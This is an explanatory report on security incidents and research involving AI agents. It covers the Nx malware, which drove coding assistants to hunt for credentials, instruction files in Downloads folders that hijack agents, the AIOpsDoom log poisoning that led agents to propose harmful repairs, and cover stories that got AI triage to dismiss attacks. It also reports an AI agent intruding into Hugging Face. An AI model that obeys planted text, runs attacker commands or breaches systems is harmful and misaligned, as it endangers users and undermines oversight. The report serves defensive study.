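In October 2026, supplier software gave outsiders, this time security researchers, a way into Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers were from Cathedral, a startup founded by four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a now-defunct US government body. They were taking part in a programme under which Anthropic rewards people who find and report security flaws. Cathedral said in a draft report reviewed by the Washington Post that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into sensitive internal systems, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026).

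The agents got in through business software made by other companies. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models among the data they reached. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including contact details for business customers and partners and some basic account records. It said that Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude or Anthropic's source code or model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.

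Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its suppliers'. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the search. This makes the agents look slower, but it strengthens the case for worrying about suppliers because, if Anthropic's account is right, its own defences held for days while a supplier's failed within a day.

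The two companies disagree about how much the intrusion matters. Cathedral called it a "wake-up call for every company in America". Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools to governments and businesses, and Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Washington Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he thought the researchers had found a significant problem, that every company found connected software difficult to manage, and that Anthropic could have done better.

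Anthropic noticed the intrusion sooner than Cloudflare noticed its own. It said that its monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This statement doesn't establish how much activity the monitoring missed. Anthropic then disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

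Neither side has named the suppliers or described the flaws, so it isn't known whether delegated tokens were involved or whether the limits that would have helped Cloudflare would also have helped Anthropic. It is also unclear how well Anthropic had separated its business software from the systems that hold its models. Cathedral's agents did not reach the model weights, but Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it accessed. The published accounts don't show whether an intruder without such limits could have gone further.

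## AI coding assistants on an infected computer: the Nx attack

In August 2025 an attacker hid malware in Nx, a free tool that programmers use to build and test software. On each computer it reached, the malware looked for AI coding assistants the owner had already installed and used them to search for files worth stealing. The Drift intruders, by contrast, stole an agent's access without using the agent. A coding assistant is an AI agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands, usually with the programmer's own permissions. Kurmi's *s1ngularity* (2025) describes the attack as one of the first documented cases of malware using such assistants for reconnaissance. The title comes from the name the attacker gave to the public pages that held the stolen data.

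### Four hours on npm

Programmers install Nx from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Anyone with the project's publishing token could release a new version there. Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, that the attacker exploited a flaw in an automated check that ran whenever someone proposed a change to Nx's code on GitHub. The check had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used them to get into the release process, copied the token and published malicious versions directly to npm.

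Versions built by Nx's release process carry provenance, a signed record of where they were built. The malicious versions had none, so the team knew they had not come from that process. But npm lets people install packages that lack provenance, so the missing record did not stop anyone from installing them.

The first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August. A user warned the Nx team about two hours later, and npm removed the bad versions of Nx at 02:44 the next morning, after a little over four hours. Kurmi says the attack lasted about five hours and 20 minutes, counting until the team cut off the compromised account at 03:52. Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* has the same sequence. A few related packages may have stayed up longer, since Kurmi's timeline shows npm removing more bad versions at 10:20.

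An npm package can include a script that runs as soon as someone installs it. The malicious script in Nx worked on macOS and Linux, with the permissions of whoever had installed the package. Some victims had not chosen to install anything. An Nx extension for the code editor VS Code triggered the script when it fetched the latest version of Nx to check the version number.

The script took GitHub and npm tokens, along with environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start and often include passwords. It then used the victim's GitHub token to create a public repository, or code store, in the victim's account and posted the data there. GitHub hid these repositories at 09:05 UTC on 27 August. By then, according to the cloud security company Wiz, the data had been public for about eight hours, and anyone could have copied it.

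More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed in this way, according to Wiz's follow-up report, *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. Intruders then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of which belonged to organisations. A few days later, the intruders published over 500 repositories from a single organisation. Wiz contacted more than 50 major victims, and the vast majority had not known they were affected. The Nx team had posted warnings in the repositories that held the stolen data, but many of those repositories were in employees' own accounts, which their employers' logs did not cover.

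Waiting to install new package versions would have been a simple protection, because npm had removed all the known bad versions within 12 hours. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, offers a check that rejects versions less than two days old, but such a rule also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

### How well the assistants searched

The script checked for command-line versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q. When it found one, it started the assistant with requests for the user's permission turned off. It gave the assistant written instructions to search the computer for files such as cryptocurrency wallets, keys and settings, and to record their locations. The malware could then collect those files. The attacker rewrote the instructions at least twice during the few hours of the attack.

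Wiz could measure the results because the attacker had published them. It collected data from more than 1,000 of the 1,700 cases and treated this sample as representative of the victims. About half had at least one of the three assistants installed, most often Claude. Some of these assistants could not run, for example because the user had no credit left or had never finished setting them up. Claude refused the request in almost a quarter of its runs, while Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because its default settings restricted which folders it could open.

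The assistants helped to take data in under a quarter of cases. This appears to be a share of all victims, since Wiz found files from 225 users in a sample of more than 1,000. If so, the search worked for nearly half of the victims who had an assistant. The security firm GitGuardian found a lower rate. The malware tried to use an assistant on 366 systems, and 95 of them (26%) produced the list of files. The two firms may have counted different groups of machines.

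Even when the assistant completed its search, it often found little of value. In many runs it looked only in Nx's own folder, and the malware took the same 14 or 15 harmless files each time. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in more than 20,000 files collected with the assistants' help. It counted over 2,000 verified secrets in the leak, so the malware's ordinary code probably took most of them.

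The sample leaves out victims who had no GitHub token, because the malware published data only when it found one. The script may have searched their computers too, and they may have been less likely to use a coding assistant.

### Does the assistant add anything?

When the script started an assistant, the intruder was already running code with the user's permissions, so the assistant could not open any file that the script could not. On this view, the assistant matters little compared with the infection.

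OpenAI had made a similar argument a week before the attack. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the chip company's security testers told OpenAI in July 2025 that a malicious package could redirect Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, by planting an instruction file. Coding assistants read these text files of standing directions when they start work in a folder. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the technique did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of the malicious package itself, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called the assessment fair because the package could already run code, but argued that redirecting the agent added a new dimension to the existing risk.

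Later evidence also suggests that AI has changed malware less than the publicity implies. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 samples for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 had appeared on customers' protected computers, and about 97% seemed to exist only in test environments and public sample collections. Ordinary detection methods caught them because AI had changed how people wrote the code rather than how it behaved when it ran. The samples ranged from programs that only borrowed an AI product's name to ones that used a model to choose their next step, so the study is better evidence about AI-related malware in general than about intruders who use a victim's own assistant.

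The opposing view is that an assistant makes malware more capable and harder to notice. The identity-management company Okta wrote in *The s1ngularity attack* (2025) that the malware went beyond simple scripts by using the problem-solving ability of tools already on the victim's machine. A script finds files whose names or locations its author predicted, so it can easily collect a token from its usual folder but would struggle to work out which of a company's 500 documents describes an unannounced product. An assistant could read the documents and find the right one. Its activity might also attract less attention, because people expect a coding assistant to open many files and contact its provider.

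The Nx attack was poorly hidden. Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions under StepSecurity's monitoring software, which flagged the installation for contacting GitHub, something a package installation should not normally do. Wiz thought that using AI might help malware evade detection but would make it less reliable, since every extra condition gave the attack another way to fail.

The results favour the first view for August 2025, but they don't settle the matter, because the attacker mostly used the assistants to find files with predictable names, which scripts already do well. A more capable assistant could help an intruder much more if the task required understanding the files, and models have improved a lot since then.

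### Refusals help, but not reliably

Some assistants refused the malware's request for what looked like a search for credentials. GitGuardian called these refusals an unintentional but potentially valuable security control. They spared some victims the extra search, but the script still took their tokens without the assistants' help.

A model's refusal is hard to rely on because the model has little evidence of who sent a request. A programmer moving to a new laptop might reasonably ask for a list of every configuration file on the old one. If malware sends the same request from the programmer's account, the model can't tell the difference. An assistant that accepted all such requests would help intruders, but it would be less useful to programmers if it refused them all. Models can also answer the same request differently from one run to the next.

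After an assistant refuses, malware can reword the request, try another assistant or fall back on an ordinary search program. Rewording doesn't always help, and Wiz linked the wording of one of the Nx attacker's rewrites to refusals. A refusal would be more useful if it set off an alert. If the provider had told a company's security team that an assistant had just refused to look for passwords, the team might have found the infection within minutes. The alert would have to come from the provider's servers, because malware could block one sent from the laptop.

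### Why an assistant cannot vouch for its own computer

Suppose the employee in the example office suspects that the laptop is infected and asks the laptop's coding assistant to check. The model probably runs on the provider's servers, beyond the malware's reach, but everything it learns about the laptop comes from programs on the laptop. If the malware has tampered with the program that lists running software, the list will omit the malware and the assistant will conclude that the laptop is clean, even though its reasoning may be sound. The malware could also edit the assistant's instruction files, or change its answer before the employee sees it.

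An intruder with the employee's permissions can change the assistant's settings and many of the programs it calls, but usually needs administrator rights to tamper with the operating system. With either level of access, asking the assistant to check more carefully doesn't help much, because it would use the same tools, which the intruder may have changed. A check from another machine is better, and attestation can help if the signed evidence comes from hardware the intruder doesn't control.

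The protections built into coding assistants are mostly meant to stop an agent from damaging a healthy computer. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent by default has no network access, can usually touch only the folder it is working in, and needs approval for certain actions. But an intruder who controls the user's account can start an assistant with weaker settings, as the Nx malware did by turning off permission requests. Gemini's folder restriction still stopped many of the malware's searches, but a better-prepared attacker might have got around it.

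### Three incidents in October 2026

In all three incidents attackers targeted coding assistants or their users, but in different ways. In one, the security firm Forever Security stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious npm package, as it described on 22 October in *Markdown Is the New Executable*. The agent had been following instructions in a text file in the computer's Downloads folder. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but Forever showed that a web page could put one there without the user's approval.

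Forever then tested similar attacks on two assistants. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Code did so in about half, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. Forever also says about half of its customers run coding agents in the Downloads folder. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its post is also advertising.

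OpenAI's argument from 2025 does not cover this case. The Nx attacker was already running code when the assistants became involved, whereas here the attacker may have had only a text file in a folder. Operating systems warn users before they run a downloaded program, but there is no reason to warn them about plain text. The agent would have been a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it would have turned the text into running code and given the attacker access they might not otherwise have had.

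Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because assistants are supposed to follow instruction files. This seems too generous, since an assistant could at least ask before following a file from a downloads folder, although some users would approve without reading it. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) advises programmers never to start an agent in a folder they don't control and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

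A week after Forever's post, on 29 October, an attacker put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the extension marketplace of Cursor, a code editor with its own AI agents. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, explains that an extension has the permissions of the editor and its user, and that this one ran as soon as the editor loaded it. The extension sent the attacker details of the computer and tried to set up lasting remote access. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, those attempts would mostly have failed, partly because the code had errors and the extension lacked administrator rights.

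The attacker had reached the marketplace through records of earlier agent sessions. Cursor explained in *An update on our recent security incident* that it had given an access key to Fireworks, an outside company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy stored traces of coding agents' work. A few of the traces, like the support cases in the Drift theft, contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential that allowed changes to the marketplace's stored copies. No flaw in Anthropic's own software made this possible, and the original source of the marketplace's extensions never carried the malicious copies.

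Aoki, the malware in the third incident, steals coding assistants' credentials without running the assistants. It is an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords and other credentials. Earlier versions concentrated on browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reported on 15 October that Symantec researchers had found new versions that also take tokens and session files belonging to Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and others. A thief can sell these credentials or use the victim's paid access to the model, and may also reach code repositories and cloud services connected to the account while posing as the victim.

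In August, Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) covered a rival to Aoki that can take data from eight AI development tools. Saved conversations may be as useful to an intruder as the tokens. According to the security company Gen Digital, they can contain source code, the names of internal machines and known technical problems, which an attacker might otherwise need days to collect. This is another way for an intruder to exploit an assistant, and the model cannot prevent it by refusing because the intruder never prompts it.

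### Defences that survive an infected computer

The most useful defences, such as keeping keys elsewhere, still work when the intruder controls everything on the infected computer. Strumpflohner recommends storing fewer secrets on programmers' machines, and the Nx team has replaced the npm tokens it used for releases with Trusted Publishing, a system in which npm verifies that a release comes from the project's release process on GitHub. This leaves no lasting token to copy. The change might not have stopped the Nx attacker by itself, because they had run their own code inside the release process and might have published from there.

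A company could protect an assistant's keys in a similar way, by keeping them on a separate service that makes approved requests for the assistant. An intruder on the laptop could still send requests through that service, but could not steal a key to use later. The service could also limit requests and keep records that someone with access only to the laptop could not erase.

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from a leaked key. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked on the morning of 28 August, about a day after GitHub had hidden the repositories. That evening, researchers warned that intruders were using stolen tokens to expose private code. If the tokens had expired after eight hours, most would have been useless by then. GitHub's mass cancellation cut the share still working to about 5% by the evening of 30 August, but more than 40% of the npm tokens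 were still valid when Wiz published its report.

The same problem affects assistants' accounts. Okta examined a collection of stolen login tokens that criminals released on 2 August 2026. On that day, 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens (29%) had not expired. Neither had 9,213 of the 9,829 Google tokens (94%), though these covered far more than Google's AI products. Some unexpired tokens may have been cancelled, so these figures are upper limits on how many a thief could have used.

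SOCRadar warns that a new password typed on an infected computer goes straight to the intruder. Cursor told affected users to replace their credentials from a computer they trusted and to consider rebuilding the infected one, because uninstalling the extension might leave other malicious programs running.

Programmers can make rebuilding routine by running an assistant on a separate, disposable computer, often rented in the cloud, that holds only the files and permissions needed for one task and is deleted afterwards. If a package like the malicious version of Nx is installed there, it can reach one project and perhaps one short-lived token, instead of every key the programmer owns. A virtual machine on an infected laptop doesn't provide this separation, because the laptop still controls it. A disposable machine also protects very little if it can open the programmer's whole home folder.

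Some actions are serious enough to need approval on a second device. After the attack, the Nx team began requiring a person to approve every release with a second proof of identity. An intruder on a programmer's laptop could start a release, but could not finish it without the approver's phone or security key. This also guards against an agent that has followed a malicious instruction file, because the agent cannot approve its own request. The approver can still be misled if the description of the release comes from the infected laptop, so the phone should show details supplied by npm or GitHub. Even then, the approver can't tell from a release's name and version number whether someone has tampered with its code.

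## Misleading logs fed to AI operations agents: the AIOpsDoom experiment

The Nx malware could use a coding assistant only after it had infected the programmer's computer. An outsider can influence some agents without infecting anything, because the logs those agents read contain text that strangers typed. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, tests this kind of attack with a tool called AIOpsDoom. The tool planted false explanations of faults in the logs of three test applications, using only what any visitor could reach. In 90% of trials, the AI agent investigating the fault proposed the harmful repair that the attacker wanted.

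### What an operations agent does

AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, means using AI to keep computer systems running. An AIOps agent works mainly from telemetry, the records that systems keep about themselves. Telemetry includes logs of single events, such as a failed login; metrics, such as how much memory a server is using; and traces, which follow one request through all the programs that handle it.

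Suppose an online shop starts showing its customers error pages. An alert starts the agent, which searches the telemetry from around that time, checks settings and runs commands. After several rounds of this, it might report that an update gave the payment program a wrong address and recommend restoring the old one. Some products leave the repair to an engineer, while others apply it without asking anyone, sometimes through a second agent. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (2025) names Cisco among the companies that have deployed AIOps, through a chat interface for administrators.

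### Why outsiders can write in the logs

Engineers want logs to record exactly what happened. If someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, the application logs that username, because an engineer may need it to tell a typing mistake from an attacker guessing names. But a stranger chose that text, and it may not be a name.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) calls cloud telemetry "partially adversary authored" because cloud providers record file names and other values exactly as their clients supply them. Manivannan and Alharthi think providers should do this. Their system sets out a decoy, a store of files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, and an agent investigates anyone who accesses it. The decoy makes the problem worse because it gives intruders a place to leave text that the agent will read. Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the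 values that the provider generates, such as which account made a request, from those that the client supplies, but they say their prototype doesn't yet protect the model from the client's text.

No part of the perimeter has to fail for this to happen. The shop wants strangers to reach its website, and the administrator has approved the connections that carry the website's logs to the agent. In the office printer example, the intruder at least had to take over the printer.

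The security company Eye Security found this weakness in OpenClaw, an AI agent that can troubleshoot itself by reading its own logs. OpenClaw stored, word for word, some of the values that outsiders sent it. Its maintainers fixed the problem before Eye Security published the finding. In the company's own test, the agent detected the planted text and raised an alert.

### The test

Pasquini and colleagues assumed a weak attacker who has no special privileges and can't edit the logs directly. The attacker doesn't know which model or agent the company uses, or which parts of a visitor's input the application records. They can only use the public application and learn what any outsider could, such as which web server it runs. The attacker gets text into the logs mainly by causing errors, because applications tend to record failed requests in detail. A burst of errors may also trigger the alert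 that starts the agent.

The agent was looking for the cause of the errors and a way to repair them. The planted text gave a plausible cause and a repair that would make sense if that cause were real, without telling the agent to abandon its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking usually means that an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its stated goal but defeats the purpose behind it, but here the attacker supplies the shortcut.

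The team ran the attack on AIOpsLab, a set of test systems for operations agents, and varied four things:

- The application was a social network made of more than twenty cooperating programs, an online shop or a hotel booking site.
- The agent followed one of two designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Flash adds supervision of the workflow and can draw on past failures.
- The model was GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI.
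- The harmful repair was to install software from a source the attacker controlled, to go back to a version with known security flaws, or to weaken a security setting.

The team ran each of the 36 resulting combinations five times on freshly installed machines, for 180 trials in all. The agents could read telemetry and run shell commands, and had up to 35 actions to reach an answer.

A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the repair the agent proposed matched the one the attacker had planted. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether they matched, and the team found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand. The 90% figure therefore measures what the agents proposed. At a company where an engineer approves each repair, the attacker would still need the engineer to agree.

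The agents often added true details to the false explanation. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied, and cited it as part of the cause. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest of the report more.

### What made the attack easier or harder

The attack succeeded in 97% of trials on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel site. Outsiders could affect the hotel site's telemetry only through the web addresses recorded in its traces. The standard encoding of those addresses, which was not designed as a defence, garbled the planted text. On the shop, the agent sometimes read none of the planted entries because there was so much other telemetry that outsiders could not affect.

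The attack succeeded less often with the better model, GPT-4.1 (84% of trials), than with GPT-4o (96%). The two agent designs differed by only two percentage points. The planted entries looked odd, since a record of an unknown username would not normally contain advice on repairing a web server, and GPT-4.1 was more likely to disregard them. In a smaller test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of responding to an alert. It used Flash and GPT-4.1, the combination that had been hardest to fool, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials.

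The team also tried ten standard prompt injections, which openly tell a model to ignore its instructions or give it a made-up reason to do so. All of them failed, even in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker. In just over half of the runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. GPT-4o usually accepted attacks that looked like the answer to its question instead of an order.

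Software for detecting prompt injection caught few of the planted entries. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them, and DataSentinel, a research system, missed 85%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry. They look for text meant to take over a model, whereas the planted entries only contained a wrong diagnosis.

### AIOpsShield hides what outsiders wrote

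Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, identifies in advance which parts of the telemetry an outsider can write and keeps those parts from the agent. It does not check whether a log entry is malicious.

This is feasible because telemetry is far more regular than email or web pages. A programmer writes the fixed wording of each log message, and the application fills in the blanks. Before deploying the agent, the defender sends a harmless marker through every input that an outsider can reach, then searches the telemetry for it. An outsider could fill any blank where the marker appears. A language model then helps write a template for each message with such a blank, separating the fixed wording from the outsider's part. The shop needed 132 templates, the social network 84 and the hotel site 12.

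When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label. The agent might read that "User#12" is not registered, without seeing what the person typed. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one username failed 500 times. The original logs stay unchanged for engineers.

When the team repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. To check whether AIOpsShield impaired normal work, they ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 on 12 ordinary troubleshooting tasks, three times each, with no attack under way. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it.

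That difference could easily be chance, but the test is too small to rule out a modest loss. The 12 tasks were also variations on only two faults, a wrong port setting and an unregistered database user, and neither depends on anything a customer typed. Some real faults do depend on customer input. For example, if the shop crashes whenever a customer's surname contains an apostrophe, AIOpsShield would hide the surname the agent needs to find the cause, and the agent would probably have to pass the case to an engineer.

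Pasquini and colleagues say that AIOpsShield can't stop attackers who can tamper with the agent's other inputs or its supply chain, for example by getting a malicious tool installed among the agent's tools. It may also miss an input that nobody found during setup, or telemetry too irregular for a template. They recommend that a person check the templates.

An intruder who already controls a machine is harder to defend against. AIOpsShield does not change the parts of a record that the application generates itself, such as the time, the error code or a temperature reading, and the intruder can falsify those too. The marker would not help detect this, because it identifies only what people can write from outside. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used this kind of control to steer automated defences. Catching such false readings would still require comparing them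 with readings from other equipment.

### Wrong verdicts in security monitoring

Security teams also use models to read logs, often without letting them change anything. Analysts receive more alerts than they can examine, so an AI assistant labels each one, summarises it or suggests a response. These logs largely record what attackers did, so they contain a lot of text that attackers chose. Planted text can't damage a server through a read-only assistant, but it can get a real attack labelled as harmless, and an analyst may then never look at it.

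*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often this works on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It tested 48 conditions, which combined four kinds of planted text, four levels of defence and three tasks. In each condition the model processed 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks and carried the planted text. The first kind was an order to ignore previous instructions. The second falsely claimed to come from someone in authority on the security team. The third imitated the log's layout so that the entry seemed to end with an official verdict. The fourth was made to look like encoded data.

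The table shows the share of attacks in which the planted text produced the result the attacker wanted. In each cell, the first figure is for a model with no defences and the second is for a model restricted to a few permitted answers.

| Planted text | Label | Summary | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt order | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
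| Imitated layout | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Fake encoding | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable. In the failed summaries, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. It rarely labeled the attack harmless outright, so a company that checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without defences. Marking each field as untrusted data lowered this to 17.3%, and adding a filter for suspicious phrases lowered it to 13.2%. Marking the fields and restricting the model to a set of permitted answers did best, at 11.8%, though a restricted model can still pick a wrong answer from the set. False claims of authority succeeded more often with marking and restriction together (33%) than with marking alone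 (15%).

These figures come from one small model and artificial logs, so they are a poor guide to how often a current product would fail. Such results also date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simple simulated analyst based on earlier research. It predicted that the blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time when the model had to label an undefended log, but the orders never succeeded against the real model in that task.

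### Letting the model choose from a fixed list

AIOpsDoom could do serious harm because the agents were free to propose any repair. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for security monitoring that removes that freedom. The model can block a network address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script that an administrator has prepared. It chooses an action and a target, such as the address to block, and never writes a command.

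Ordinary software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form, for example that an address is formatted like an address. It inserts the target into a prepared command and checks the completed command before sending it to the target machine. Text in a log might still influence which action the model picks, but an attacker can't use it to run a command of their own.

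Koutidis and colleagues tried this with phi4, a model small enough to run on one desktop or laptop. They simulated three kinds of attack, which produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. For password guessing, it proposed blocking an address 36 times and chose the right one each time, including for one alert that contained planted text. For a malicious program, it correctly chose to stop the program but took the target from the wrong part of the alert, and the check on targets would have rejected it. For misuse of a valid account, it made four proposals to block the attacker's address when it should have proposed disabling the account. The system carried out none of the 41 actions because the team had set it to require a person's approval.

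They count both kinds of mistake as contained, which is fair for the malicious program. The other mistake was contained only in that blocking an address does little damage. An intruder with a stolen account could come back from another address, and an analyst who saw that the system had responded might think the incident was over.

A fixed list of allowed actions limits the kinds of harm an agent can do, but the model can still choose wrongly from it. Koutidis and colleagues accept that an attacker may influence the choice of action and target. If an agent blocked the address of the shop's payment provider, the action would pass every format check, since the address is real and blocking is allowed. A separate list of things the agent must never block or disable would help.

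The list also suits some jobs better than others. It excludes both the three harmful repairs in the AIOpsDoom test and the legitimate versions of those repairs, such as updating a program or restoring an old setting. Koutidis and colleagues say that such work needs either a longer list or a person's approval. Each addition to the list would make an operations agent more useful but would also give an attacker another action to exploit.

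Their paper also reports tests of a separate filter that screens the model's input. Detection of malicious text rose from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary log lines, but the filter raised the typical delay from 0.3 to 14 seconds. These results don't measure the fixed list. For the 200 test cases, the team took harmful requests from existing collections and disguised them as log entries. They differed greatly from the plausible diagnoses in AIOpsDoom, so the filter might do much worse against those.

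### Orders and falsehoods

In these experiments, the models usually resisted overt commands in text but did much worse with false claims relevant to their task.

AIOpsDoom's planted text gave a false cause but also recommended a repair, so the experiment doesn't establish what an agent would do with a plain false statement, such as a log entry wrongly recording that a disk is full. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In November 2026, Canale tested two Google models, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the newer Gemini 4, on sorting alerts in a simulated company. Fixed instructions planted in the logs caused flash-lite to dismiss one attack and Gemini 4 none. Canale then had another model invent innocent explanations for the suspicious activity, for example that a member of staff had authorised it. These "cover stories" contained no instructions.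 On the first attempt, they got flash-lite to dismiss 22% of the attacks it had previously caught, and Gemini 4 to dismiss 17%. When the attacker could see each verdict and try again up to eight times, the figure for flash-lite rose to 56%. Gemini 4 got no worse over four attempts.

The 17% is about four attacks out of 24, so it is a rough estimate. Real attackers would also rarely see the verdicts. Even so, the newest model in these tests ignored all the planted instructions but still accepted some of the false claims.

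Canale had told the models to treat log fields as data, but a model can follow that instruction and still rely on a false statement in a log. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from choosing an agent's actions, would not correct false data either. AIOpsShield removes text according to who could have written it, without checking whether it is true. If the agent needs the text, it has to confirm the claim elsewhere. For instance, a claim that an engineer authorised some activity should match an entry in the company's record of approvals.

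Some agents also confuse information with instructions when no attacker is involved. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on investigating faults in cloud systems. Some of the logs were harmless reports of old incidents that listed the repairs people had already made. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B tried to run potentially dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. The other six models did so in at most 4%. An agent that repeats an old repair because it read about it in a log could cause an outage.

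### Results for newer models

The published AIOpsDoom results cover only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old. Shah ran the closest test on newer models in April 2026. He planted commands, many disguised as official repair procedures, in 32 cloud logs and similar records, and ran each case five times per model. His software intercepted the commands, so none took effect. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command exactly as written in 86% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and GPT-4o in 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

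The newer Claude models clearly did better, but their scores might not carry over to AIOpsDoom. GPT-4o was tested in both experiments, and it was fooled in 96% of AIOpsDoom's trials compared with 53% of Shah's. The two teams measured success differently, but AIOpsDoom was probably the harder test, partly because it tailored the false explanation to the fault the agent was investigating. Sonnet 4.6 also tried to run other potentially dangerous commands in 19% of the trials with planted text and in none of those with harmless logs, so the text seems to have affected its behaviour even though it recognised most of the attacks.

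Shah found that telling the agents to report their findings and not carry out repairs helped almost every model. Seven of the eight then ran the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, although Llama still did so in 30%. Removing the tools for making changes would be safer, since it doesn't depend on the model following the instruction. With either precaution, the agent can still make a wrong diagnosis and pass it on to an engineer.

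Canale limited the damage from wrong verdicts by deciding beforehand which alerts the model could dismiss. In his full system, ordinary software scores each alert, and the most serious ones go to analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The model can dismiss other alerts only if it reports high confidence. Over three simulated two-day periods, the software detected 127 attacks and sent 102 of them straight to analysts. Gemini 4 could have hidden the other 25 but hid none, and it cut false alarms from about 18 a day to 6. Cover stories for seven attacks also failed to hide any of them. Gemini 4 dismissed the targeted alert in two of these attacks, but each had set off another alert based on records that the attacker couldn't write to. In three further periods without cover stories, the model hid four of the 23 attacks that it could have hidden.

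## AI investigators inside a breached network: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The company's security team also used AI agents to investigate, and these had to work from records of a network they knew had been breached. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous system had carried out the whole attack and that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models, which it was evaluating at the time, were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gave a detailed timeline and a less flattering account of the alerts.

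### From one worker to several clusters

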